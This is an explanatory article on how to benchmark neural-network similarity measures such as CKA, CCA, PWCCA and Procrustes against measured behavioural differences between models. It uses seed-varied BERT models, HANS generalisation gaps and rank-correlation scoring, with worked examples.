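# Benchmarks that test interpretability tools against functional differences between models

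## What does it mean to test an interpretability tool against functional differences?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained machine learning model, whereas ordinary testing looks only at the model's outputs. Among its tools, a saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a classification, a feature visualisation shows the kind of input that most strongly activates some part of a network, and a similarity measure gives a single number for how alike two networks are inside. There are usually several tools for the same job, and they often disagree. One way to choose among them is to collect models with known differences in behaviour, apply each tool, and check whether its output reflects those differences. Similarity measures provide the simplest example.

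A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each containing many units, or neurons. Each neuron responds to an input with a number, its activation. If a researcher runs n inputs through the network and records the activations of the p neurons in one layer, the resulting n × p table is the layer's representation of those inputs. A similarity measure takes two such tables, made from the same inputs, and returns one number, which is higher when the tables are more alike. A dissimilarity measure, or distance, returns a number that is lower when they are more alike. The tables can't be matched column by column, because the two layers may have different numbers of neurons, and even when the numbers are equal, the twelfth neuron of one network has no particular counterpart in the other. Each measure therefore has to ignore some differences between the tables and count others,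 and existing measures differ in which ones they ignore.

### Two measures, the same networks

A network's weights (its adjustable numbers) start at random values, and the training examples arrive in shuffled order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so running the same training procedure with two different seeds gives two different models. It seems a similarity measure should show whether the two models learn the same representations.

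Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, trained ten small image classifiers that differed only in seed. For each layer of one network they looked up the most similar layer of another, and counted how often it sat at the same position. With centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure they proposed, this happened 99.3% of the time. With the mean coefficient from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical technique, it happened 1.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. So the same ten networks either have neatly corresponding layers or have none, depending on the formula. (The contrast was not universal: on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, all the measures did reasonably well.)

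In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) searched two networks for matching groups of neurons, meaning groups whose activations could be reproduced from each other as weighted sums, within a set tolerance. The share of neurons that belonged to any match was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks really learn different things or whether their matching method measures similarity poorly, but their experiment could not settle the question.

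The layer-matching test cannot settle the question either. It rewards a measure for pairing up corresponding layers, which assumes that networks from different seeds resemble each other, and that was the point at issue. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) sees this problem throughout the field. Researchers can compare a measure with other measures, check its stability, or test it on changes whose importance they have argued for but not observed. The paper says this is why the choice among measures remains open after a decade.

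### Sensitivity and specificity

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes treating a similarity measure like a diagnostic test. In this view, the measure implicitly sorts pairs of representations into two classes, "essentially similar or importantly different", so it can be graded on sensitivity and specificity. A sensitive measure responds to changes that alter what the network does, and a specific one does not respond to changes that leave its behaviour the same. A measure needs both properties, because a formula that returned a large distance for every pair would be perfectly sensitive and one that always returned zero would be perfectly specific, yet both would be worthless.

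They began with two informal trials. The one for specificity used pairs of BERT models (BERT is a language model from Google) that differed only in random seed, and measured the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both. Under PWCCA, a weighted variant of CCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of its own network, so changing the seed affected the distance more than a large change in depth did. CKA did better on this test.

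To test sensitivity, they damaged a representation by deleting its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary, starting with those of least variation. They measured how much information was lost with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the representation, here to tell positive from negative film reviews. They called a distance detectable once it exceeded the distance between two models with different seeds. On BERT's last layer, CKA exceeded this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, by which point the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). PWCCA exceeded it at about 55%, when the probe's accuracy was still 75%.

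Each measure fails one trial, but the deletion trial is better supported than the seed trial because it includes a measured drop in the probe's accuracy. The seed trial rests mostly on the intuition that a different seed should not matter, supported by the fact that models differing only in seed tend to agree on ordinary test data. Ding and colleagues warned that this intuition would need refining. The reason is a finding about BERT from two years earlier.

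### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

A model like BERT first learns to fill in missing words across a large body of general text (pretraining), then adapts to a particular task using labelled examples (fine-tuning). In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on the same data. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small added classifier and the order of the examples. The task was natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

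The 100 models were nearly interchangeable on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Their accuracy on these examples, called in-distribution accuracy and measured by a standard test set, ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label on 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then measured out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that differ in kind from the training data. They used HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which certain shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words of the second sentence occur in the first will predict that it does. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on pairs of this general type, where all the words overlap but the entailment fails, and from 0% to 66% on simple swaps of subject and object.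 Ding and colleagues, who reused the models, reported a range of 0 to nearly 60% on HANS.

Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so even the best of these models were hardly good at the task. They differ in how consistently they rely on the shortcut. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better group as using syntax and the worse group as treating a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. It also cites work by Juneja and colleagues in which splitting the 100 models by HANS score gives nearly the same groups as splitting them by basin, the region of low error where a model's weights settled during training. The difference in behaviour therefore goes with a difference inside the models, which a tool misses if it reports all 100 as the same.

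*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named this phenomenon and described it more broadly. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may generalise differently, and a procedure that checks only ordinary accuracy cannot choose between them, so accidents such as the random seed determine which one it returns. The paper's simplest example comes from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average length of an infection. Early case counts determine that difference but not the individual values of β and D. Many pairs of values fit the data equally well, and the peaks they predict can differ by orders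 of magnitude.

The same thing happens in full-sized networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a model's rank on the clean images had little or no relation to its rank on the corrupted ones. On brightened images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. In another experiment, they fine-tuned 100 BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are. Ordinary test scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but the models differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. The correlation between their associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

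Accuracy can also hide differences, since two models may reach the same score by getting different examples right. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned models that both score 60% while only 20% of their predictions overlap. The ResNets of D'Amour and colleagues are a real case. Their accuracies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, yet two of the models disagreed on about half of the images. Their average accuracy was 26%, which left many images they could get wrong in different ways. A functional difference can therefore mean a gap in a chosen score or a rate of disagreement between outputs, and a tester has to specify which.

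### Why seeds make good test material

Models that differ only in seed share their architecture, training data and ordinary accuracy, so a tool cannot pass by detecting an obvious outward difference. Anyone with enough computing power can also produce many such models. But the method assumes that the difference in behaviour leaves a trace in the representations. If it did not, failing to detect it would not be a flaw in a similarity measure.

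Recent evidence supports the assumption, at least in a small artificial setting. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. The models' final pretraining losses (the error that training minimises) all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, using examples that never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, and tested it on examples that did. Accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When they trained two models that had scored poorly to reproduce the internal activations of a very good one, the two models' accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they trained them to reproduce its outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 0.07. The good model's advantage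 was in its representation, and training the other models to match its outputs on ordinary text did not transfer that advantage. A similar transfer of activations worked in two Pythia language models, though only from the deeper layers.

Changing the random seed does not always produce large differences between models. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers language models pretrained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and reports that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares models' next-word predictions at successive points in training. The predictions first converged across seeds, then diverged, then slowly converged again. This reconvergence was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. A tester therefore has to measure how much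 the collected models differ before using them, because a tool's poor score means little when the models barely differ.

### The counter-audit

Ding and colleagues observed that many interpretability tools serve as audits of models, but that it is often unclear which characteristics of a model a given tool audits. They called their approach, which tests the tools themselves, a counter-audit. The tester gathers models with known differences in behaviour, runs the tool on them, and checks whether its output reflects those differences. For similarity measures, the score is a rank correlation, which shows how closely the order of the measured distances matches the order of the behavioural gaps.

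The idea also applies beyond seeds and similarity measures. Ding and colleagues suggested testing tools on models with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone has trained in so that certain inputs cause a wrong answer. A tool meant to explain the model's predictions ought to reveal the backdoor.

Testing an interpretability tool on known differences between models helps establish whether to trust it when the differences are unknown. Although behaviour can be measured directly, a measure computed from a model's representation may point to behaviour that nobody had thought to test. Ding and colleagues made this argument against a proposal to define the distance between two representations as their difference in accuracy on a handful of probing tasks, which they said may not capture every difference. The 100 BERTs, for example, looked alike on the ordinary test set and differed only on a test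 built around particular shortcuts.

Khaous and Wisniewski are less satisfied with this kind of test. They class it with the internal controls and want a reference that is independent of the systems being compared. Their example is the acoustic layout of vowels, which phoneticians can recover from a recording without a neural network. The objection has some force against the seed trial, where the verdict rested on intuition. It has less force against a HANS score, because English grammar determines the right answers regardless of what the models do. But the two references check different claims, because a HANS score describes outputs and the vowel layout describes how a representation should be arranged.

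### Human judgement and formal proxies

Counter-audits differ from older ways of evaluating interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted those into three kinds in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Application-grounded evaluation gives an explanation to the people who would use it, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do their work better. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output from an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features they use. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much evaluation at the time rested on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

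A counter-audit is closest to functionally-grounded evaluation because neither needs human subjects, but "functional" means something different in each. A formal proxy such as brevity is a property of the explanation, and a short explanation can be wrong about the model. People may also prefer an explanation that is merely plausible. A counter-audit compares the tool's output with something the tester has established about the model itself, so a neat or persuasive output gets no credit unless it tracks the model's behaviour. Finding out whether a doctor or an engineer could use the output still takes an experiment with people.

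## How do the main similarity measures work, and why do they disagree?

Let A be the n × p matrix of one layer's activations, with inputs as rows and neurons as columns, and let B be the n × q matrix of another layer's activations for the same inputs. Before comparing them, researchers usually subtract each neuron's average activation, so that only the variation between inputs remains. They then divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖A‖ for A. Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.

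Each principal component of a table has a singular value, which is larger when the activations vary more along that component. After the preparation, the squared singular values add up to 1, so each square is its component's share of the total variance. Much of the disagreement between measures comes from how much weight they give to components with a small share.

### Linear CKA

CKA avoids the problem of matching neurons by comparing inputs instead. For every pair of inputs, it takes the dot product of their two rows in A, multiplying the activations neuron by neuron and adding up the results. The dot product is large when the two inputs produce similar activations. These dot products form an n × n table, AAᵀ, and the same procedure on B gives BBᵀ. The two tables have the same shape even if the layers have different numbers of neurons. Linear CKA treats each table as a long list of numbers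 and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

Kornblith and colleagues showed that a comparison of neurons leads to the same number:

CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

AᵀB is a p × q table of the dot products between every neuron in A and every neuron in B. The CKA score runs from 0 to 1, and the CKA distance is 1 minus the score. Linear CKA compares two inputs by their plain dot product. Other formulas for the similarity of two inputs, called kernels, give other versions of CKA, but Kornblith and colleagues found that a common non-linear kernel gave similar results in most of their experiments. Statisticians have known the linear version since the 1970s as the RV coefficient.

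### The CCA family

Canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted sum of A's neurons and a weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the n inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The method then looks for a second pair of sums with the highest possible correlation, ρ₂, on the condition that the new sums are uncorrelated with the first ones. It continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. If A is the smaller layer, this gives p correlations between 0 and 1, and the simplest distance uses their mean:

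mean-CCA distance = 1 − (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

The mean counts every direction equally, however little the activations vary along it. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, objected to this. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found many correlations still changing well after the network's performance had settled. They concluded that those directions were probably noise that the network did not need, and that the plain mean would usually underestimate similarity. Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), uses a weighted mean:

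PWCCA distance = 1 − (Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ) / (Σᵢ αᵢ), where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, aⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of A's neurons, scaled to length 1. The column aⱼ holds the activations of A's j-th neuron, and ⟨hᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is the dot product of the two. The weight αᵢ is large when hᵢ accounts for much of the activity of A's neurons. Morcos and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic representations that shared some signal and differed in their noise. As the share of noise grew, the plain mean fell sharply, while the weighted mean stayed largely stable. One drawback is that the weights come from A alone, so the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A.

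An older variant, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), removes noise by keeping only the largest principal components, usually enough to cover 99% of the variance. It then computes the unweighted mean of the canonical correlations.

### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance compares the tables directly, after turning one to fit the other. Think of each input as a point whose coordinates are its activations. Rotate or reflect A's cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to B's, and add up the squared gaps that remain:

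Procrustes distance = min ‖AQ − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 nuc(AᵀB)

The minimum is over all orthogonal matrices Q (rotations and reflections), and nuc is the nuclear norm, the sum of a table's singular values. If the layers differ in width, columns of zeros fill out the narrower table. Multiplying out the square gives the second form. Q does not change the size of A, so it affects only the cross term, and the best Q makes that term equal to the sum of the singular values of AᵀB. Ding and colleagues use neurons as rows, so their last term should be the nuclear norm of ABᵀ. Their printed formula has AᵀB, with the transpose on the wrong matrix.

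Ding and colleagues use the squared distance, which lies between 0 and 2 for prepared tables. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) explains that its square root is a true metric, which means, among other things, that the distance between two representations is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Squaring preserves the order of the distances, so it does not affect a rank correlation.

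### Neighbours and pairwise distances

Other measures ignore more of the geometry. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes several that depend only on which inputs lie close together. Jaccard similarity lists each input's k nearest neighbours in A and in B, divides the number on both lists by the number on at least one, and averages over the inputs. A score of 1 means every input has the same k nearest neighbours in both representations, though the distances may be quite different.

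Distance correlation measures the straight-line distance between every pair of inputs in each representation, centres the two resulting tables of distances, and computes a normalised correlation between them. It can detect non-linear relationships that CCA misses. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also compares two tables of distances, usually by computing a rank correlation between them.

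These are only a few of the existing measures. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 in *ReSi*. They complained that researchers often proposed a new measure along with a new quality criterion, without applying the older ones.

### What each measure ignores

A measure is invariant to a change if the change never affects its score. All the measures here are invariant to reordering the neurons. They differ in which of three larger kinds of change they are invariant to: rotating or reflecting the cloud of points, multiplying all activations by one number, and applying any invertible linear map. An invertible linear map reversibly replaces the neurons' activations with weighted sums of those activations. It can stretch one direction a thousandfold and leave the others unchanged.

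| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| PWCCA | counted, through the weights | ignored | counted, through the weights |
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | counted |
| Procrustes | ignored | ignored only if the tables are normalised first | counted |
| Jaccard (with cosine similarity) | ignored | ignored | counted |
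| Distance correlation | ignored | ignored | counted |

The argument for ignoring every invertible linear map is that the next layer could undo it. That layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so if someone applied such a map to the activations and adjusted the layer's weights to match, the network's output would be exactly the same. It therefore seems odd to call two layers different when they differ only by such a map.

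Kornblith and colleagues gave three replies. First, they proved that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, weighted sums of its neurons can generally reproduce any pattern of activations over those inputs. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps therefore gives every such layer the same score, whatever the network has learned. Second, these maps affect training, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance. Third, they observed that networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components, so the relative sizes of the directions carry information that a measure discards if it ignores them.

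The theorem settles the matter for wide layers and few inputs. In other cases, the first side is concerned with what a following layer could compute, and the second with what trained networks do in practice. Both preferences have drawbacks. Kornblith and colleagues found that attention and feed-forward sublayers in Transformers differ consistently in the scale of their features. CKA showed this difference as a checkerboard pattern, but CCA could not show it because its scores don't change when features are rescaled. Conversely, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives pairs of representations whose CKA score approaches zero even though weighted sums of one representation's features reproduce the other perfectly.

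Even rotation can do harm. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations built so that each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating them removes the meanings that make them readable, but most of the measures in the table would show no change.

### One table, two choices

CCA, CKA and Procrustes all use the singular values of AᵀB, but they differ in whether they whiten A and B first and whether they square the singular values. Whitening a representation means rescaling its principal components so that they all have the same variance. Mean CCA whitens A and B before forming AᵀB, so the singular values are the canonical correlations, and then averages them. Procrustes adds up the singular values without whitening. CKA also skips the whitening, but adds up the squares of the singular values.

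*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) defines a family of measures that runs from CCA (α = 0) to Procrustes (α = 1), where the adjustable number α sets how much to whiten the representations. Kornblith and colleagues describe a similar family that runs from CCA to CKA, but considered it less useful for exploration because the user has to choose the setting.

A small example shows the effect of both choices. Suppose A and B each have two principal components and share their directions exactly. A's squared singular values are 0.9 and 0.1, so its first component carries 90% of the variance. B is A with the smaller component deleted and the rest rescaled to size 1, so its squared singular values are 1 and 0.

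- For CKA, ‖AᵀB‖² is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The two terms below the line are √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.906 and 1. The score is about 0.994 and the distance about 0.006.
- For Procrustes, the only non-zero singular value of AᵀB is √0.9 ≈ 0.949. The squared distance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.949, or about 0.10.
- For mean CCA, the first canonical correlation is 1 and the second is 0, because B has nothing left in that direction. The distance is 0.5.

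PWCCA falls between the last two. Its distance is 0.25 when the weights are taken from A, in proportion to the singular values, and 0 when they are taken from B, because the deleted direction then has no weight.

So the same deletion produces a negligible distance under one measure and half the maximum distance under another. The gap grows for smaller components. If the deleted component held 1% of the variance instead of 10%, the Procrustes distance would fall about tenfold, to 0.01, and the CKA distance more than a hundredfold, to 0.00005. The mean-CCA distance would still be 0.5. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives the general rule that, when a single component changes, the effect on CKA grows with the square of that component's variance, while the effect on normalised Bures similarity, a close relative of Procrustes, grows in proportion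 to it.

Keeping both of A's components but rescaling them so that each carries half of the variance reverses the order. The CKA distance is now about 0.22 and the Procrustes distance about 0.21, while mean CCA and PWCCA both give a distance of exactly 0. Whether CCA or CKA is more sensitive therefore depends on the change. CCA responds to whether a direction exists, regardless of how much variance it carries, while CKA responds mainly to changes in the directions with the most variance.

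Which of these responses is right depends on how the rest of the network uses the small component. Deleting it changes nothing if it holds only noise, but if it holds the one feature that separates two classes, the network can no longer tell them apart. The formulas don't take this into account. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) does relate the scores to the information that can be decoded with the best linear readout, a weighted sum of activations that comes as close as possible to a target quantity. It shows that CKA and CCA amount to the average agreement between the best readouts from A and from B over a range of possible tasks, and that the Procrustes distance sets an upper limit on how far the readouts can differ. But the average can be high even when the readouts disagree greatly on one task, which may be the one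 a tester cares about.

### Chance scores and the choice of inputs

The measures also disagree because some give high scores by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated representations score above zero on CKA. The expected score grows roughly with the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. For two tables of pure noise with 768 neurons, 1,000 inputs and equal variance in every direction, it is about 0.43. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but wider models still tend to score higher simply because they are wider. Measures based on shared neighbours have a much lower baseline. If the score is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, the expected score by chance is k/(n − 1), where n is the number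 of inputs. That is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, regardless of the layer's width.

Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match also inflates the score. The maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the rows of one table, so that its inputs no longer matched the other's, and recomputed the score each time. They applied the same search over layers to the shuffled data and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling produced.

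The correction changes the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a prominent 2024 claim that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between image models and text models. Both CKA-type measures and neighbour overlap had seemed to support it. After the correction, most of the trend in the CKA-type measures disappeared, while a significant overlap of neighbours remained. The measures therefore disagree about the hypothesis, and part of their earlier agreement was an artefact of model size. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

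The choice of inputs can matter as much as the formula. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA, CKA and Procrustes to rank 27 representations of speech by how well each reproduced the acoustic layout of vowels. The three rankings were almost the same, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Much of that agreement came from easy cases, such as telling trained networks from untrained ones. Removing the untrained networks and other controls left 16 representations and lowered the correlations to between 0.78 and 0.91.

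They then kept the measure fixed and varied the vowels compared. In English, pretrained models had an advantage of about 0.05 over simple spectral features, but two random selections of five vowels gave estimates of that advantage that differed by 0.15 on average. The ranking of the models was more stable. With 14 vowels per selection, the rankings from two selections correlated at 0.93. This is somewhat reassuring for tests that score a measure by rank correlation, provided the set of inputs is not too small. However, these results concern averages over vowel categories, while most comparisons of neural networks use individual inputs.

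### The two trials, in light of the formulas

The two informal trials by Ding and colleagues are now easier to understand. The table adds the results for Procrustes. The distances in the seed trial are averages over five pairs of models.

| Measure | Seed trial | Components deleted before detection (last layer) | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | layer 7 is closer to every layer of its own network than to layer 7 of the other | about 55% | 75% |
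| Procrustes | a change of seed counts for less than a gap of four to five layers | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | layer 7 is closer to layer 7 of the other network than to layers 4 or 10 of its own | 97% | 63% |

Ding and colleagues suggest that changing the seed mostly adds noise to the small principal components, while the layers of a single network pass those components on more or less intact. CCA gives small components a lot of weight, so it places the layers of one network close together and networks with different seeds far apart. CKA depends almost entirely on the largest components, which networks with different seeds share. In Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers, two networks shared only about ten directions in the second-to-last layer, matching the ten classes they had to distinguish.

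CKA's score depends mostly on the largest components, which explains both its success in the seed trial and its failure in the deletion trial. BERT's layers have 768 neurons, so deleting 97% of the components leaves about 23, yet the CKA score hardly changes as long as the largest ones remain. Mean CCA ignores component size, so its distance from the original equals the fraction of components deleted. Procrustes neither squares the components' sizes, as CKA does, nor equalises them, as mean CCA does, and it placed in the middle in both trials.

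Whether PWCCA fails a seed test depends on how the test is set up. In the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, it found the corresponding layer only 11.1% of the time in convolutional image networks, but 87% to 96% of the time in Transformers, depending on where in the sublayer they took the activations. PWCCA failed the test of Ding and colleagues on BERT, which is also a Transformer, but that test makes a different comparison. Layer matching compares a layer in one network only with layers in a network trained from another seed, so adding the same constant to all those distances doesn't change which layer is closest. Ding and colleagues compared distances between networks with distances inside one network, so a measure that adds a large constant for any change of seed can fail their test and still match layers correctly.

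### Why the trials rest on intuition

The seed trial rests on the assumption that a change of seed is unimportant, and it includes no check on whether the paired models behaved differently. It also provides no standard for how many layers of depth a change of seed should be equivalent to.

The deletion trial measures a loss in accuracy, but its threshold relies on the same assumption that differences between seeds don't matter. If they do matter, the threshold doesn't measure noise, and a deletion that stays below it may still be important. The trial also uses only one probe, and components that are useless for judging film reviews could be essential for another task. Finally, there is no rule for how much accuracy a layer must lose before a measure should respond. PWCCA crossed its threshold when the probe had lost 5 percentage points. Ding and colleagues counted this as a better result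 than CKA's, but someone who considers that loss trivial could call PWCCA oversensitive.

The assumption that a measure should report no difference between models trained from different seeds had to change. The 100 fine-tuned BERT models of McCoy and colleagues vary widely in HANS accuracy, but a measure that reported no difference between them would still meet the seed trial's standard. The stricter requirement is that the distance between two seeds should be large when the models behave differently and small when they do not. Ding and colleagues later found that PWCCA's response to the seed partly followed HANS accuracy.

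This does not answer the original criticism of PWCCA. The HANS result shows that a seed can matter, but not that it mattered for the five pairs in the seed trial, whose models differed in pretraining seed and had no fine-tuning. For models of that kind, Ding and colleagues measured probe accuracy at each layer and found that it depended strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed. Judged by probe accuracy, a measure should not be more sensitive to the seed than to depth.

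## How is a benchmark suite built and scored?

Ding and colleagues turned the comparison with probe accuracy into a general scoring procedure. It needs a distance d, which is the tool under test, and a functionality f, which assigns one number to each representation.

1. Collect a set S of representations that differ along one or more chosen axes, such as seed or layer depth.
2. Choose one member of S as the reference, A. If f is an accuracy, take the representation with the highest accuracy.
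3. For every representation B in S, compute the functional gap |f(A) − f(B)| and the distance d(A, B).
4. Report the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances.

A suite is a collection of small benchmarks, each pairing one set with one functionality. Step 4 uses only the order of the distances because their sizes aren't comparable across measures. The same deletion can give a far smaller distance under CKA than under Procrustes, and neither distance can be converted into points of accuracy.

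### A worked example

Suppose four models, W, X, Y and Z, fall short of the reference model's accuracy by 2, 5, 10 and 20 percentage points. Two tools give these distances from the reference:

| Model | Accuracy gap | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| X | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Kendall's tau is computed from every pair of models. A pair is concordant if the model with the larger gap also has the larger distance, and discordant if that model has the smaller distance.

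| Pair | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W and X | concordant | discordant |
| W and Y | concordant | discordant |
| W and Z | concordant | discordant |
| X and Y | concordant | concordant |
| X and Z | concordant | concordant |
| Y and Z | discordant | discordant |

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tool 1 scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tool 2 scores (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33, so its distances tend to get smaller as the functional differences get larger.

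Spearman's rho ranks the n models once by gap and once by distance, and takes the difference D between each model's two ranks:

rho = 1 − 6 ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

Tool 1 only swaps Y and Z, so ΣD² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Tool 2 ranks W fourth, X first, Y third and Z second. The rank differences are 3, 1, 0 and 2, so ΣD² is 14 and rho is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. Most of that sum comes from W, the model closest to the reference in accuracy, which tool 2 ranks as the furthest away.

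Four models are too few for a real test, since a random ordering reaches a tau of 0.67 or more one time in six. The result would also depend on whether step 3 counts the reference. Read literally, the step covers every member of S, including the reference, whose gap and distance are both zero. Counting it would add four concordant pairs and raise the two taus to 0.8 and 0.2. In a set of 100 models, including the reference, it would account for only 99 of 4,950 pairs.

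Near-ties are a problem in a suite of any size. Tau gives a pair of models the same weight whether their gaps differ by 15 points or by a tenth of a point, and in the second case their order may be due to chance in the test data. Ding and colleagues therefore call it crucial that the models in S vary widely in their behavior as measured by f.

### What to vary

The language part of the suite by Ding and colleagues uses four kinds of set, and the vision part adds a fifth.

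| Axes | Representations | What a tool must do to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer depth | 12 layers of 10 BERT models | respond more strongly to depth than to the seed, as probe accuracy does |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | 10 BERT models, each at 14 levels of deletion | register lost information in a layer over the background of seed differences |
| Fine-tuning seed | the 100 BERTs of McCoy and colleagues | detect differences in generalisation between models with the same pretrained weights |
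| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | 100 smaller BERTs, from 10 pretraining seeds with 10 fine-tuning seeds each | detect such differences when the pretrained weights differ too |
| Training seed | 100 small image classifiers trained from scratch | detect them between models that share no training at all |

They also built a smaller vision set that varies depth, using the 14 layers of five image classifiers. The whole suite has 30,480 examples by their count, but this counts each representation again for every functionality. Of these examples, 26,600 come from 14 layers of the same 100 image classifiers, tested on 19 kinds of image corruption.

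Deletion is the only axis on which the tester changes the representation directly, so the direction of the change is certain, because a layer with fewer components can't hold more information. But the damaged layers are artificial, so a tool could be good at detecting missing components and still miss the ways trained networks actually differ.

Seeds avoid that problem, but how much the models can differ depends on the stage of training at which the seed changes. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, copied partly trained language models and continued training each copy on differently ordered data. Copies that separated later disagreed less in their predictions. Fine-tuning seeds change only the last stage of training, so they should produce small differences. The 100 BERTs are an exception only on HANS. For *ReSi*, the benchmark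 of 24 measures, Klabunde and colleagues started from different pretrained models because they judged that fine-tuning a single pretrained BERT with different seeds changed it too little.

Ding and colleagues suggested further axes of variation, including the amount of training data, shuffled labels and the architecture. These produce larger differences in behaviour but also introduce confounders. For example, if the set mixes wide and narrow networks, a measure whose chance score grows with width could correlate with accuracy just because the wider networks are more accurate. The *ReSi* tests that compare distances with predictions vary only the training seed to avoid such confounders.

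### Which behaviour to measure

OOD accuracy describes the whole model rather than one layer, as probe accuracy does, so Ding and colleagues compared the 100 BERTs one layer at a time and averaged the 12 rank correlations. They computed the representations from ordinary sentences, not from HANS, so a good score meant that a tool had detected a difference in generalisation using inputs on which the models behave almost identically. However, a difference in the models' outputs may come from the classifier on top and not from the layer being compared. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledged this problem and used only the last layer before the classifier in most of their tests.

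Neither kind of accuracy shows whether two models get the same examples wrong. Two models that each label 80 of 100 images correctly may make the same 20 mistakes and never disagree, or make them on different images and disagree on 40. The disagreement rate separates the two cases:

disagreement = (inputs that receive different labels from the two models) / (all inputs)

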